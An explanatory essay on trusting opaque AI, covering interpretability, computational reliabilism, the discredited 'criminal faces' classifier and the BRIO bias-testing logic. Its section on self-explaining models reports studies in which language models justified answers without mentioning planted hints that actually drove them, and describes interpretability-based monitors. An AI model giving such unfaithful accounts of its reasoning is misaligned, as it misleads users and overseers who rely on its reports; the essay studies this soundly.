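Sutter and colleagues' finding raises a long-standing philosophical question about what it takes for one thing to represent another. Philosophers could also help clarify the field's own definitions. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe features as any interpretable properties encoded in neurons and, more formally, as directions in the space of activity. These definitions may not pick out the same things, since a direction might not correspond to anything a person could name and a property might be present without having its own direction.

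*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that philosophers should be continuing partners who clarify the field's concepts, refine its methods and assess what is at stake in interpreting AI systems. It uses three open problems to illustrate what philosophy could add. The case is partly persuasive. Researchers who confuse the information a network contains with the information it uses will misread their probes, and that is a conceptual mistake before it is a statistical one. However, computer scientists also drew this distinction themselves and built experiments that delete a piece of information from a network to see whether its behaviour changes.

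Ayonrinde and Jaburi made a more specific proposal in 2025, to grade mechanistic explanations by the virtues that philosophers look for in scientific theories, such as simplicity. This could help when several explanations fit the data. But it cannot settle the choice between A and B in the credit check, because the two circuits are exactly alike, and an extra intervention was needed to settle it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also reports that many incompatible circuits can remain even after researchers select for both faithfulness and small size.

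It is hard to name a finding about a particular network that either proposal changed. Interventionism is more likely to have changed results, since researchers use it to decide which experiment to run, but much of the credit for that belongs to Pearl, whose mathematics let computer scientists calculate the effects of interventions.

### Models that explain themselves in words

Explanations are easier to get from language models, because people can ask for them. Many models also write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps that comes before the answer. These accounts are easy to read, but a model can learn to write plausible explanations without learning to describe its own computation. The same answer is usually compatible with many plausible explanations.

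Researchers have tested models' explanations by planting a cause for an answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards wrong answers, for example by making "(A)" the correct option in every worked example in the prompt. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the models justified the wrong answers without mentioning the nudge. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models had evidently used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

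Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the model's written reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake or cutting it short. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the text. Results varied widely by task. This experiment measures something different from the experiments with hints, because a model may rely heavily on its written reasoning and still leave out an important influence on its answer. There is therefore no single rate of faithfulness, and figures for models from 2023 and 2025 may not hold for models in use now.

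Some newer systems do part of their reasoning in internal states and never put it into words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research from 2026 which found that these states often did not cause the answers that followed them. If a lender's chatbot attributes a refusal to a missed payment, the lender should remove the missed payment from the input and ask for a new decision to see whether it changes.

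### From complete explanations to useful tools

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced that the company's interpretability team would no longer focus on fully explaining neural networks. Giving a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes safety work that could be useful within 18 months.

Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made better progress, and some of Anthropic's monitors for its deployed models are already based on them. A monitoring tool needs to detect particular kinds of trouble often enough, without too many false alarms, but it doesn't need to describe everything the model computes. The team can measure both detection and false alarms by testing the tool on cases with known answers, which is close to what Watson asked of explanations. However, a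 fluent description of a model's internal activity can be as wrong as a fluent sentence from the model itself. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

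## Trusting an output without an explanation

A monitoring tool can be worth using even if nobody can fully explain its alarms, as long as it catches enough problems. The same might be true of a credit model or a program that recommends drug doses. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends a general theory of this kind, computational reliabilism, according to which believing an algorithm's output is justified when the algorithm is reliable, whether or not anyone can see inside it. Durán first developed the theory with Nico Formanek in 2018 for computer simulations and now applies it to machine learning.

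### Justification from inside and outside

Supporters of transparency look for justification inside the algorithm. As Durán defines their view, a person is justified in believing an output just in case:

1. somebody has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm got to that output;
2. the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm really got there that way.

Durán holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means only adequate for the purpose. The people who specified, coded and maintained it must also have used a variety of reliability indicators, which are any methods, metrics, expertise or practices that give reason to count an algorithm as reliable.

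The theory adapts Alvin Goldman's account of ordinary knowledge. Someone who sees a barn on a clear day can know it is there without knowing how eyes work, but should be more careful in fog. Durán judges an algorithm's reliability by how it would perform over a suitable range of cases, so a short run of lucky results is not enough.

Science already depends on this kind of trust. Peters (2024) points out in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that researchers do not have full access to their own thinking either, and may rationalise their conclusions afterwards. Other scientists can still trust the results because of outside checks such as replication, training in methods and reporting guidelines. Peters thinks developers and independent auditors could provide similar checks for opaque AI, though current ones may be less thorough.

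Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in an algorithm. If a second program explains the first, users need a reason to trust the second program, and making that program transparent would raise the same question again. But users can test an explanation against the original model, for instance by entering the changed application that a counterfactual describes. Reliabilists face a similar regress, because the test data and the experts who vouch for an algorithm must also be reliable. Durán and Jongsma also list transparency among the indicators of reliability and call it necessary, which seems inconsistent with their claim that reliabilism does not require it.

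### Three types of indicator

Durán sorts the indicators into three types. One type, technical performance, covers how well developers have built and tested the program. If a program predicts the course of a disease, its developers can compare the predictions with the records of similar patients to estimate its margin of error. Past failures are also informative. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup to stop a software fault from hurting someone.

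Scientific practice covers the concepts, theories and expertise that go into a program. BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system, searches a network of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. In 2020 researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The suggestion made biological sense because the drug inhibits a protein that helps the virus enter cells. Durán imagines a version of the system that found the same drug only by looking for patterns in data. He thinks researchers would not be justified in believing its output until they had related it to existing knowledge of the disease and run clinical trials.

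The social construction of reliability covers the debates, replications and tests through which a community accepts or rejects an algorithm. After a team proposed baricitinib, Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as herpes. The team largely agreed that this was a danger for some patients, and research on the drug continued.

Good technical and scientific work can still leave a misunderstanding for other people to find. One model that predicted the risk from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected the care those patients had received. Doctors, however, assumed the predictions presupposed the same care for everyone. Durán uses the case to show why social scrutiny matters. The case also supports some transparency, because somebody had to notice what the model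 had learned about asthma.

### The "criminal" faces

Durán's main example is a program that he thinks nobody should have believed. Wu and Zhang (2016) trained classifiers to sort identity photographs of Chinese men into criminals and non-criminals. About 730 of their 1,856 photographs showed men they counted as criminals. Their best classifier, a neural network, was 89.51 per cent accurate, while calling every man a non-criminal would have been about 61 per cent accurate. Their paper now appears with their *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*.

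They also reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.954. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen criminal than to a randomly chosen non-criminal, so it measures how well the scores rank people, whatever threshold the program uses to call someone a criminal. Durán takes the figure to mean that the network classified about 95 per cent of the faces correctly, but an AUC is not a percentage of correct answers, and Synced's *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images* (2017) lists it separately from the accuracy.

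Accuracy depends on that threshold. Suppose two criminals score 0.4 and 0.3, and two other men score 0.2 and 0.1. Both criminals rank above both other men, so the AUC is a perfect 1. If the program calls people criminals only when they score above 0.5, it clears all four men, and its accuracy is 50%.

Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained the network again to check that it had not memorised its training photographs. Its accuracy dropped to 48 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The real labels evidently correlated with something in the photographs, but this test could not identify it.

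The network may have learned to recognise the source of the photographs. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) point out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that the non-criminals' pictures came from the internet, while the criminals' came from police notices about wanted suspects and from a city police department. Any consistent difference between the two collections would have let the network sort them without learning anything about criminals. Random labels are unrelated to the source too, so a network that recognised only the source would also have dropped to chance. The random-label test was therefore not, in Mayo's terms, a severe test of the claim that faces reveal criminality.

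Wu and Zhang reply that they cropped the pictures to the face and tried to rule out differences in cameras and image compression. But they admit they could not control for the men's socioeconomic status, and expect the network would have done worse if they had. Most of the non-criminals' photographs came from the websites of organisations such as estate agencies and law firms.

The labels would have been a problem even with better photographs. Bowyer and colleagues imagine pictures of one person taken before any thought of crime, after deciding to commit one, after committing it, in prison and after release. A developer has to choose where the label changes to "criminal", and so assume that an intention, an act or a verdict alters the face. The only alternative is to believe that some people are born criminals and that their faces show it. The label also depends on which law is applied, since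 an American who uses marijuana may be breaking federal law but not state law.

### How often an accusation would be true

Even a much better classifier would mostly accuse innocent people if offenders were rare. Take an imaginary program that flags 95 per cent of offenders and clears 95 per cent of everyone else, and suppose that 1 person in 100 is an offender. Among 10,000 people, it flags 95 of the 100 offenders and 495 of the 9,900 others. The share of flagged people who are offenders is

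$$\frac{95}{95+495}\approx 0.16.$$

Wu and Zhang did a similar calculation to reassure critics who thought the network dangerous. Using a detection rate of 89 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent and a crime rate of 0.36 per cent, they found that someone the network flagged would have only a 4.39 per cent chance of breaking the law. They oppose any practical use of the network.

Their figures also show a problem with Durán's definition, which requires true outputs "most of the time". About 93 per cent of the network's outputs would be true because it would correctly clear most people, but more than 95 per cent of its accusations would be false. A program that cleared everybody would be right 99.64 per cent of the time and would never catch anyone. Anyone who applies the definition should therefore calculate reliability separately for each kind of output.

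### Whether the theory found the fault

Durán gives the network some credit for its technical performance but mainly faults the scientific practice behind it. The program used no research on the psychological, social or economic sources of crime, and it treated "criminal" as a simple fact about a person. He also thinks it lacked the social scrutiny that could have supported its claims. This diagnosis is fair, but criminologists could have reached it without a theory of justification.

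The theory also did not lead Durán to the problem with the photographs. He credits Wu and Zhang with addressing issues in the choice of pictures, but Bowyer and colleagues found the flaw by asking where the pictures came from. In this case, the theory mostly restates what experts in the field already knew. It might still help people outside the field, for example by prompting a police force to consult a criminologist before it buys such a program.

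The case is a weaker argument against transparency than Durán suggests. He treats the appeal to a high AUC as justification from inside the algorithm, but an AUC comes from comparing outputs with labels, and he himself counts accuracy among the indicators from outside the algorithm. A heatmap like the ones that exposed the watermark on the horse photographs might have shown what the network was using.

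### From belief to treatment

Durán and Jongsma apply the theory to medicine, where an opaque program could do patients a lot of good. They imagine one that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff would be justified in trusting a dose if the program was reliable, and the evidence for that could include:

- comparisons with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or only a poor simplification;
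- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the judgement of experts.

They are most interested in expert judgement, partly because a program may be reliable in one hospital but not in another. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses.

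Durán and Jongsma concede that a justified belief does not by itself justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable program detects a raised risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a dangerous infection. Two doctors who both prioritize safety may still disagree, with one giving antibiotics at once and the other waiting for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

Both doctors could be reasonable, since they can agree about the risk and still disagree about what to do. In an invented example, the risk is 20 per cent and unnecessary antibiotics count as 1 unit of harm. If late treatment of a real infection counts as 3 units, waiting has an expected harm of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and treating at once has 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so it is better to wait. If late treatment counts as 6 units, waiting has an expected harm of 1.2, so it is better to treat at once.

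Patients may also weigh the harms differently. A program that ranks treatments by how long people live will not suit someone who would rather suffer less than live longer. Durán and Jongsma therefore want programs to offer several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects, for doctor and patient to discuss.

The refused loan applicant has more reason to be dissatisfied than these patients. Evidence that the system is reliable might justify the bank's belief that an applicant is likely to default, but it would not give the applicant a reason to accept or dispute the refusal. The bank's evidence is also incomplete, because the bank cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid.

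### Evidence that connects the model to the world

According to Doboszewski and Elder's *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), Sullivan thinks that opacity is less of an obstacle to understanding a phenomenon than *link uncertainty*, which means having too little evidence that the model is connected to what it is supposed to be about. In the case of the "criminal" faces, a complete account of Wu and Zhang's network would show which features of a photograph it used, but it would give no reason to think that those features had anything to do with crime.

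The same idea explains why some opaque models cause little concern. Astronomers already know how asteroids show up in telescope images, so they do not need a classifier that finds asteroids to establish this connection. Doboszewski and Elder give this as a case with no worrying link uncertainty.

Opacity can still make link uncertainty harder to reduce. If researchers do not know whether a network relies on the shape of the mouth or the source of the photograph, they cannot tell which connection needs evidence. They then need at least some insight into what the model has learned, and Boge singled out the lack of such insight as one kind of opacity.

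### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys objected in a 2020 lecture that an algorithm's reliability cannot depend only on how often it is right. A mistake may be too rare to affect the algorithm's record but bad enough that people should no longer call the algorithm reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) treats this as a serious challenge and illustrates it with the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked. The software tried to store a number for horizontal velocity as a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, and Ariane 5's number was too large.

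Durán's answer depends on what caused the error.

| Cause | Example | What users should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | A one-off miscalculation | Run the program again under similar conditions, and treat the error as systematic if it recurs |
| Changed conditions | People start wearing masks, which a face-recognition program cannot handle | Suspend judgement until the old conditions return or developers adapt the program |
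| An incorrect indicator | Facial measurements as a basis for identifying criminals | Adopt a better indicator when one becomes available, and give up beliefs that it undermines |
| A missing indicator | NarxCare, a drug-risk program, flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were in her name | Let the relevant community examine the case and, if necessary, override the earlier assessment |

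The advice to run the program again works for a temporary hardware fault, but not for a chatbot that chooses its words partly at random. If the chatbot makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 1,000 runs, a second run has only a 0.1 per cent chance of repeating it. A tester would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake again. No one can rerun a rocket launch either. Durán accepts this and treats Ariane 5 as a case of an incorrect indicator.

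All four answers apply only after an error has done damage. Durán says he aims to protect justified assessments of reliability, not to recommend ways of preventing errors, but someone choosing a system needs to know beforehand how bad its errors could be. Developers could also use his answers as excuses, blaming every failure on luck, new conditions or an indicator nobody had thought of. They could guard against this by stating in advance which failures would make them withdraw the system.

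Humphreys's standard seems too strict, though, if it means that one terrible mistake always makes an algorithm unreliable. Durán points out that baricitinib may harm patients with weak immune systems, but that this is no reason to distrust BenevolentAI's suggestion for everyone else. A sensible response to a serious error would be to restrict the system's use until someone knows how far the problem extends.

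### What the user has to know

A reliable program can still mislead someone who misreads its output. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that reliability is a property of the whole process that leads to a person's belief. They discuss KIARA, a project to develop rescue robots for hazards such as dirty bombs. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may think there must be a door, while someone who knows the program's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user but not for another.

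A police officer who doesn't know the limits of the robot's radiation map could make a more dangerous mistake and think a room is safer than it is. The robot's designers built it to detect radiation from solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. Gamma rays can also overlap with alpha or beta rays in a way the map does not show.

Schmidt and Blatt hold that users who want to act responsibly need their own reasons to trust a system, even if it is reliable, and that these reasons should be stronger when more is at stake. They compare this to remembering that a bank opens on Saturdays. Memory may be good enough if a late deposit means a small fine, but if it means disaster, the customer should check the opening hours.

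Few police officers can assess the software in a robot, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to examine the machine and the training of its users. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model", which lists the main components, the important design choices, the problems they foresee and what they have done about them. Here Schmidt and Blatt draw on Ramón Alvarado's *Challenges for computational reliabilism* (2024), which emphasises that people need some knowledge of how a system works to anticipate the sources and nature of its errors.

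Evidence from outside a system covers only the conditions in which it was collected, and predicting what the system will do in other conditions often takes some knowledge of how it works inside. For example, Ariane 5 reused software from Ariane 4. Ariane 4's successful flights could not have shown at what velocity that software would fail, but an engineer who knew about its 16-bit limit could have worked this out before the Ariane 5 launch.

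Certifiers would also need a way to combine the evidence. Durán admits that he has no complete answer to what to do when indicators conflict, or how much weight to give each one. For example, a hospital might have to choose between a diagnostic program that is 96 per cent accurate but has no known biological basis, and one that is 91 per cent accurate but uses established biology. Durán says that an indicator's importance depends on the context, which is plausible, but two certifiers could both follow the theory and recommend different programs.

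### Rules for imaging black holes

Minimum requirements would avoid some of the difficulty with weights, and Doboszewski and Elder propose a set of them for astronomy. They write about the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio telescopes around the world to make pictures of black holes. Its data are so sparse and noisy that many pictures would fit them. Analysis is also slow. The picture of the black hole M87* published in 2019 used data from 2017, and results published in 2025 used data from 2021. Machine learning could speed up the analysis.

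For further observations of familiar objects, Doboszewski and Elder would trust an opaque method on three conditions:

- its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities;
- researchers keep track of biases that their design choices may introduce;
- researchers have tested it in a domain that they had already explored by other means.

To trust it in a new domain, they would also require its results to agree with those of independent methods.

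A search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope archive shows how people can manage an opaque method. Volunteers identified 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used their classifications to train a classifier. The classifier found 2,487 possible new trails, and the researchers confirmed 1,701 of them, or about 68 per cent. It was useful despite its false alarms because experts checked what it found, but that check would not reveal any trails it had missed.

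PRIMO, a method for sharpening pictures of black holes, illustrates what the independence requirement rules out. Its developers trained it on 30,720 simulated images, and it produced a picture of M87* about twice as sharp as the original. The telescope cannot resolve the extra detail, so that detail depends on what the simulations assume. The training also used an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the 2019 results, so agreement with those results is not fully independent support. Doboszewski and Elder do not consider the extra detail reliable. The developers also published a version blurred to the telescope's normal resolution.

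Opacity is a bigger problem when a method fails. No single simulation of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, meets all eleven constraints from observations. Astronomers cannot tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the calculation is inaccurate. They detected the failure through outside checks, but to fix it they need to know more about how the simulations work.

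Philosophy deserves only modest credit here so far. The telescope's researchers were already comparing pictures from several methods, and Doboszewski and Elder modeled their conditions on that practice. When Doboszewski and Elder wrote, the collaboration had not yet used machine learning in its official publications on imaging. But philosophers belong to a working group for the next generation of the telescope, so the conditions could still influence which methods it adopts. Mistakes do less harm in astronomy than in banking or medicine, so opaque methods are easier to try there.

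### Models that people use for almost anything

The conditions for imaging black holes are hard to apply to general-purpose models, such as large language models, because people use them for many tasks on which nobody has tested them. Buijsman argues that assessing reliability requires a way to decide which cases to include. Suppose a chatbot answers 99 per cent of routine legal questions correctly, but only 60 per cent of unusual ones. Its expected score on a test of 95 routine questions and 5 unusual ones is about 97 per cent, but a lawyer who asks it only unusual questions will get a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time.

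Even a small change of setting can make a model unreliable. Doboszewski and Elder describe a model that estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, with an error of up to about 10 per cent. It could not do this for galaxies from a different set of simulations, although both sets were supposed to represent the same kind of universe. The changes may be much larger for a chatbot, whose users may ask about contracts and then about medical symptoms.

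An agent's good record on single steps is weak evidence that it will complete a long task correctly, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and mistakes are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Computational reliabilism can support only narrow claims about such a model's reliability, for example that a particular version extracts dates from a certain kind of contract with few errors. For an untested task, users need an independent check on the output, such as looking up a cited case or repeating a calculation with other software. A second chatbot is a poorer check, because two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. If no good check is available, users should follow Durán's advice about changed conditions and suspend judgement until somebody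 has tested the model on that kind of task.

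## Testing an opaque classifier with a logic of trust

People can test a program without seeing inside it by running it many times and comparing its outputs with those it should produce. Many reliability indicators are tests of this kind. The Italian project BRIO (Bias, Risk and Opacity in AI) tried to write such tests as formal proofs and then to build software on the same ideas. The logician Giuseppe Primiero led the project from June 2022 to May 2025, and his philosophy department at the University of Milan worked with four other Italian institutions.

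The University of Milan's official project record, *BIAS, RISK, OPACITY in AI*, sets out four objectives. Readers can compare them with the publications the record lists, the programme of the university's *final research meeting* and the papers on the software.

| Objective | Result |
|---|---|
| Analyse how bias and risk undermine trustworthy AI, and what meaningful human control requires | Papers on trust, data quality and bias |
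| Build a formal catalogue of types of bias and risk | A talk at the closing meeting that analysed biases with DOLCE, a general-purpose formal ontology |
| Design logics for reasoning about trustworthy AI, and tools for verification | Several logics, and a program that detects bias and scores risk |
| Reduce the opacity of machine-learning models by explaining them through features that lie between raw inputs and outputs | No such module in the papers on the software |

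The project did best on logic and verification. Only one of the 20 titles on Milan's list, a volume of workshop proceedings, mentions explanation, though the partner institutions may have published work on it elsewhere.

### How a proof ends in trust

The project's main logic is probabilistic typed natural deduction, which D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero (2022), in *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*, developed for programs whose outputs vary. In natural deduction, each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by a named rule. "Typed" means that each output carries a label for its kind, such as "heads" or "female". A line of a proof is called a judgement, and a typical one looks like this:

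$$\Gamma \vdash \mathit{toss}_{100} : \mathit{Heads}_{30/100}$$

It means that, under the assumptions Γ, 100 runs of the process "toss" gave heads 30 times. Γ might include the assumption that the coin is fair, so heads and tails each have a probability of 0.5. Or Γ might leave the probabilities unknown, so each could be anything from 0 to 1. A closed program can therefore appear in a proof even if nobody knows how it works.

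A proof about such a program has four steps.

1. Someone runs the program and records each output.
2. The sampling rule turns the record into a frequency. If a die shows 1, 1, 5 and 6, the frequency of 1 is 2/4.
3. The update rule merges batches. If the next four throws include a single 1, the combined frequency is 3/8.
4. The trust rule compares the frequency with a reference distribution, which states how the program ought to behave.

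Written partly in words, the trust rule is:

$$\frac{\Gamma:\ \text{output } \alpha \text{ should have probability } a \qquad \Delta:\ \text{its frequency in } n \text{ runs is } f \qquad \text{distance between } f \text{ and } a \text{ is at most } \varepsilon(n)}{\text{trust the program for output } \alpha}$$

Anyone who has established everything above the line may conclude what is below it. Γ contains the reference distribution, and *ε(n)* is the tolerance, which depends on the number of runs. Δ contains the assumptions about the program and may be entirely unknown. If the distance is greater than the tolerance, a corresponding rule lets the prover conclude distrust.

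In their examples, D'Asaro and colleagues set the tolerance with a 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of probabilities compatible with the observed count. An unknown die shows a five in 5 of 10 throws. The interval runs from 0.19 to 0.81 and excludes 1/6, the probability for a fair die, so the proof ends in distrust. Another 20 throws produce only 3 fives, bringing the total to 8 in 30. The interval now runs from 0.12 to 0.46 and includes 1/6, so the proof ends in trust.

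### Ten applications or thirty

The same rules apply to a commercial, closed-source program that shortlists job applicants. D'Asaro and colleagues compare the share of women on its shortlist with the share in the Italian population, about 51 per cent. Suppose 7 of 30 sampled applications are from women. The interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.42 and excludes 0.51, so the proof ends in distrust. It would have ended in trust with any number of women from 10 to 21.

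With 10 applications, however, the program passes with as few as 2 women. (D'Asaro and colleagues give the upper limit as 9, but the exact interval they use for coins excludes 9.) The program can therefore pass with 20 per cent women and fail with 23 per cent.

This is because small samples vary more by chance. If each place on the shortlist had a 51 per cent chance of going to a woman, a sample of 10 would include 2 women or fewer about 5 per cent of the time. A sample of 30 would include 7 or fewer only about 0.2 per cent of the time. A count falls outside the interval when the chance of one at least that extreme, in the same direction, is below 2.5 per cent.

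A test like this can mistakenly fail a program that matches the reference or pass one that does not. The table gives the approximate chance of each mistake, using the exact interval and an invented biased program that gives women 30 per cent of places.

| Applications sampled | Program that matches the reference fails | Biased program passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 30 | 3% | 41% |
| 100 | 4% | 1% |

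The 95 per cent interval keeps the chance of distrusting an unbiased program below 5 per cent at any sample size, but only a larger sample reduces the chance of trusting a biased one. "Trust" is therefore a misleading name for the result when the sample is small. A program that shortlisted five men and no women would still be rated "Trust", because the chance of an unbiased program producing that list is just under 3 per cent. In Mayo's terms, the program has not passed a severe test, since a biased one would probably have passed too.

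The verdict on the die changed from distrust to trust as the throws accumulated, so a supplier who chooses when to stop sampling might stop as soon as the program passes. An employer who wants to rely on the result should fix the sample size in advance and make it large enough to detect the amount of bias that would matter.

### What the logic adds to a statistical test

A statistician could reach both verdicts with an ordinary binomial test, which uses the same probabilities. D'Asaro and colleagues describe trust as a form of hypothesis testing. Their logic adds a proof that records the reference, the number of runs, the tolerance and the rule behind each line. A rejected applicant's lawyer could dispute the line that states the reference population. A careful statistical report could contain the same information, but a formal proof is invalid if it omits a premise that its rules require.

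A computer could also check the proof. An earlier logic from the same group, without probabilities, already works with the proof checker Coq, but D'Asaro and colleagues left a Coq version of the probabilistic logic to future work. Such a version could check only that each step follows the rules, not whether the supplier had picked the 30 applications to make the program look good.

The logic also has rules for combining components, which could be more valuable because real systems often chain several programs together. One rule multiplies the probabilities of the outputs of two independent processes. D'Asaro and colleagues present a theorem that this and certain other steps preserve trust, so a pair of trusted components would itself be trusted.

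The theorem does not hold for pairs as stated. Suppose one program extracts qualifications from applications and another checks references. Each should always be right but is right in 90 per cent of runs, and the tolerance is 0.15. Both count as trustworthy, because 0.9 is 0.1 away from 1. But both are right together with a frequency of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is 0.19 away from 1 and outside the tolerance. The proof assumes that the pair's distance cannot exceed the larger of the two separate distances, and here it does. Adding the two tolerances would give a safe limit, in this case 0.30, but the limit would grow with every component.

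The systems must also be independent, which real ones may not be. Two programs trained on the same past hiring decisions may make mistakes about the same applicants, and multiplying their frequencies then gives the wrong result for the pair.

Later work has extended this approach to copies. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) defines four relations between a copy and its original, under which the copy may be justifiably, equally, weakly or almost trustworthy, and investigates what happens when people copy the copies. That question would matter to anyone who has tested one version of a model and received another. *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (2026) uses a different logic, which treats trust in a statement as evidence that a proof of it exists. Its simple example is a program that returns whatever number it receives, which someone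 can verify by reading the code. Nobody outside the company can check a closed shortlisting program this way, so counting its outputs is the more practical basis for trust.

### Choosing the reference and the groups

The verdict depends heavily on the reference population. A shortlist of 10 with three women would pass if women made up 51 per cent of that population, but D'Asaro and colleagues show that it fails if they make up 70 per cent. The logic has no rule for deciding which figure is right.

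The national population is a doubtful benchmark for hiring. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for a job, and the program shortlists a quarter of each. The shortlist has 20 men and 5 women, so the proof would end in distrust even though men and women had the same chance. Comparing the shortlist with the applicants would avoid this. But if the job advertisement had discouraged women from applying, that comparison would hide the problem. Someone has to decide whether to test the program or the whole hiring process.

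The tolerance is also a choice, which D'Asaro and colleagues say depends on the application. A 99 per cent interval would flag fewer fair programs as biased but miss more biased ones.

The choice of groups limits what a test can find. In *Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI*, Quaresmini and Primiero (2023) argue that controlling accuracy across groups is not enough to prevent discrimination. If a dataset allows only "male" and "female", it has no correct label for a non-binary person, and a transgender person's label may be right at one time and wrong at another. They propose checking whether the set of labels is complete and whether individual labels are still current. The shortlisting proof uses only two gender labels, so it could not detect a program that rejected every non-binary applicant.

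### From the logic to a program

The project's software, also called BRIO, came out of a partnership with the company Alkemy. *BRIOxAlkemy* (Coraglia, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. A user uploads a dataset with a model's outputs and marks a feature such as age or gender as sensitive. The program then compares each group's outputs with a reference distribution or with another group's outputs. If two groups differ too much, it can repeat the comparison within subgroups, such as men and women with the same payment history, to check whether something else accounts for the difference.

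For comparisons between groups, the user can choose between two measures. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability of an outcome. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each group's distribution *P* or *Q* lies from their average, *M*:

$$D_{JS}(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)}{2},\qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$$

The choice of distance measure can decide whether the program reports a possible violation. Suppose a model refuses 30 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. The total variation distance is 0.10, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.008. For both measures, the automatic threshold lies between 0.005 and 0.0275 if the user asks for high rigour, and between 0.0275 and 0.05 for low rigour. The program would therefore always report a possible violation using total variation distance. Using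 Jensen–Shannon divergence, it would report one only at high rigour, and only if the threshold were below 0.008.

The threshold becomes stricter as the groups grow, much as the tolerance in the logic does, but it is not a confidence interval and has no stated error rate. By default, the program examines subgroups of 30 people or more. If 15 men and 15 women each have a 30 per cent chance of refusal, the numbers refused will differ by 3 or more about a third of the time by luck alone. This gives a total variation distance of at least 0.20, four times the loosest threshold.

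The software therefore leaves out some of the logic. LUCI Lab's *Logics for algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, from Primiero's research group, describes the software as grounded in the logic. But the program returns True or False with a ranked list of subgroups, and the papers on it describe no proof that a user could check.

Coraglia and colleagues tried the method on three models that predicted credit-card defaults in Taiwan. At low rigour, it reported a possible violation for education in all three models and no violation for sex in any of them. They conclude that a more powerful model tends to produce more skewed predictions, but the distance they quote for sex is smaller for the strongest model (0.0138) than for the simplest (0.0278). The gap between men and women varied considerably with payment history, which supports their decision to check subgroups.

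### The credit-scoring evaluation

Coraglia, Genco and colleagues (2024) report the fullest test in *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool*. They used the German Credit Dataset, which has 1,000 cases, each with 20 input variables and a record of whether the person defaulted. They built a scorecard, a model that gives points for each characteristic and adds them up, and counted scores of 550 or more as good. The scorecard ranked borrowers reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.8.

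They compared men with women, four age bands with one another, and foreign with domestic workers, using Jensen–Shannon divergence and high rigour. They repeated the comparisons among people who were similar on six financial features, such as savings and credit history.

A new module combined the results into a risk score from 0 to 1. For each test *i*, it adds up the comparisons *j* that exceeded their thresholds:

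$$R_i=\sum_j q_{ij}\,\sqrt[3]{\varepsilon_{ij}}\,\sqrt[3]{e_{ij}}\,w_{ij}$$

Here *q* is the share of all cases that are in the comparison, *ε* is the threshold, *e* is the amount by which the divergence exceeds *ε*, and *w* is a weight. The user can give more weight to differences between broad groups or to differences between people who are alike in many other ways. Because of the cube root, an excess eight times as large only doubles the contribution. The overall risk is the average over all tests.

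Coraglia and colleagues then calculated the same scores for the recorded defaults, to see whether the model was more discriminatory than its data.

| Feature | Recorded defaults | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.00165 | 0.00226 | +37% |
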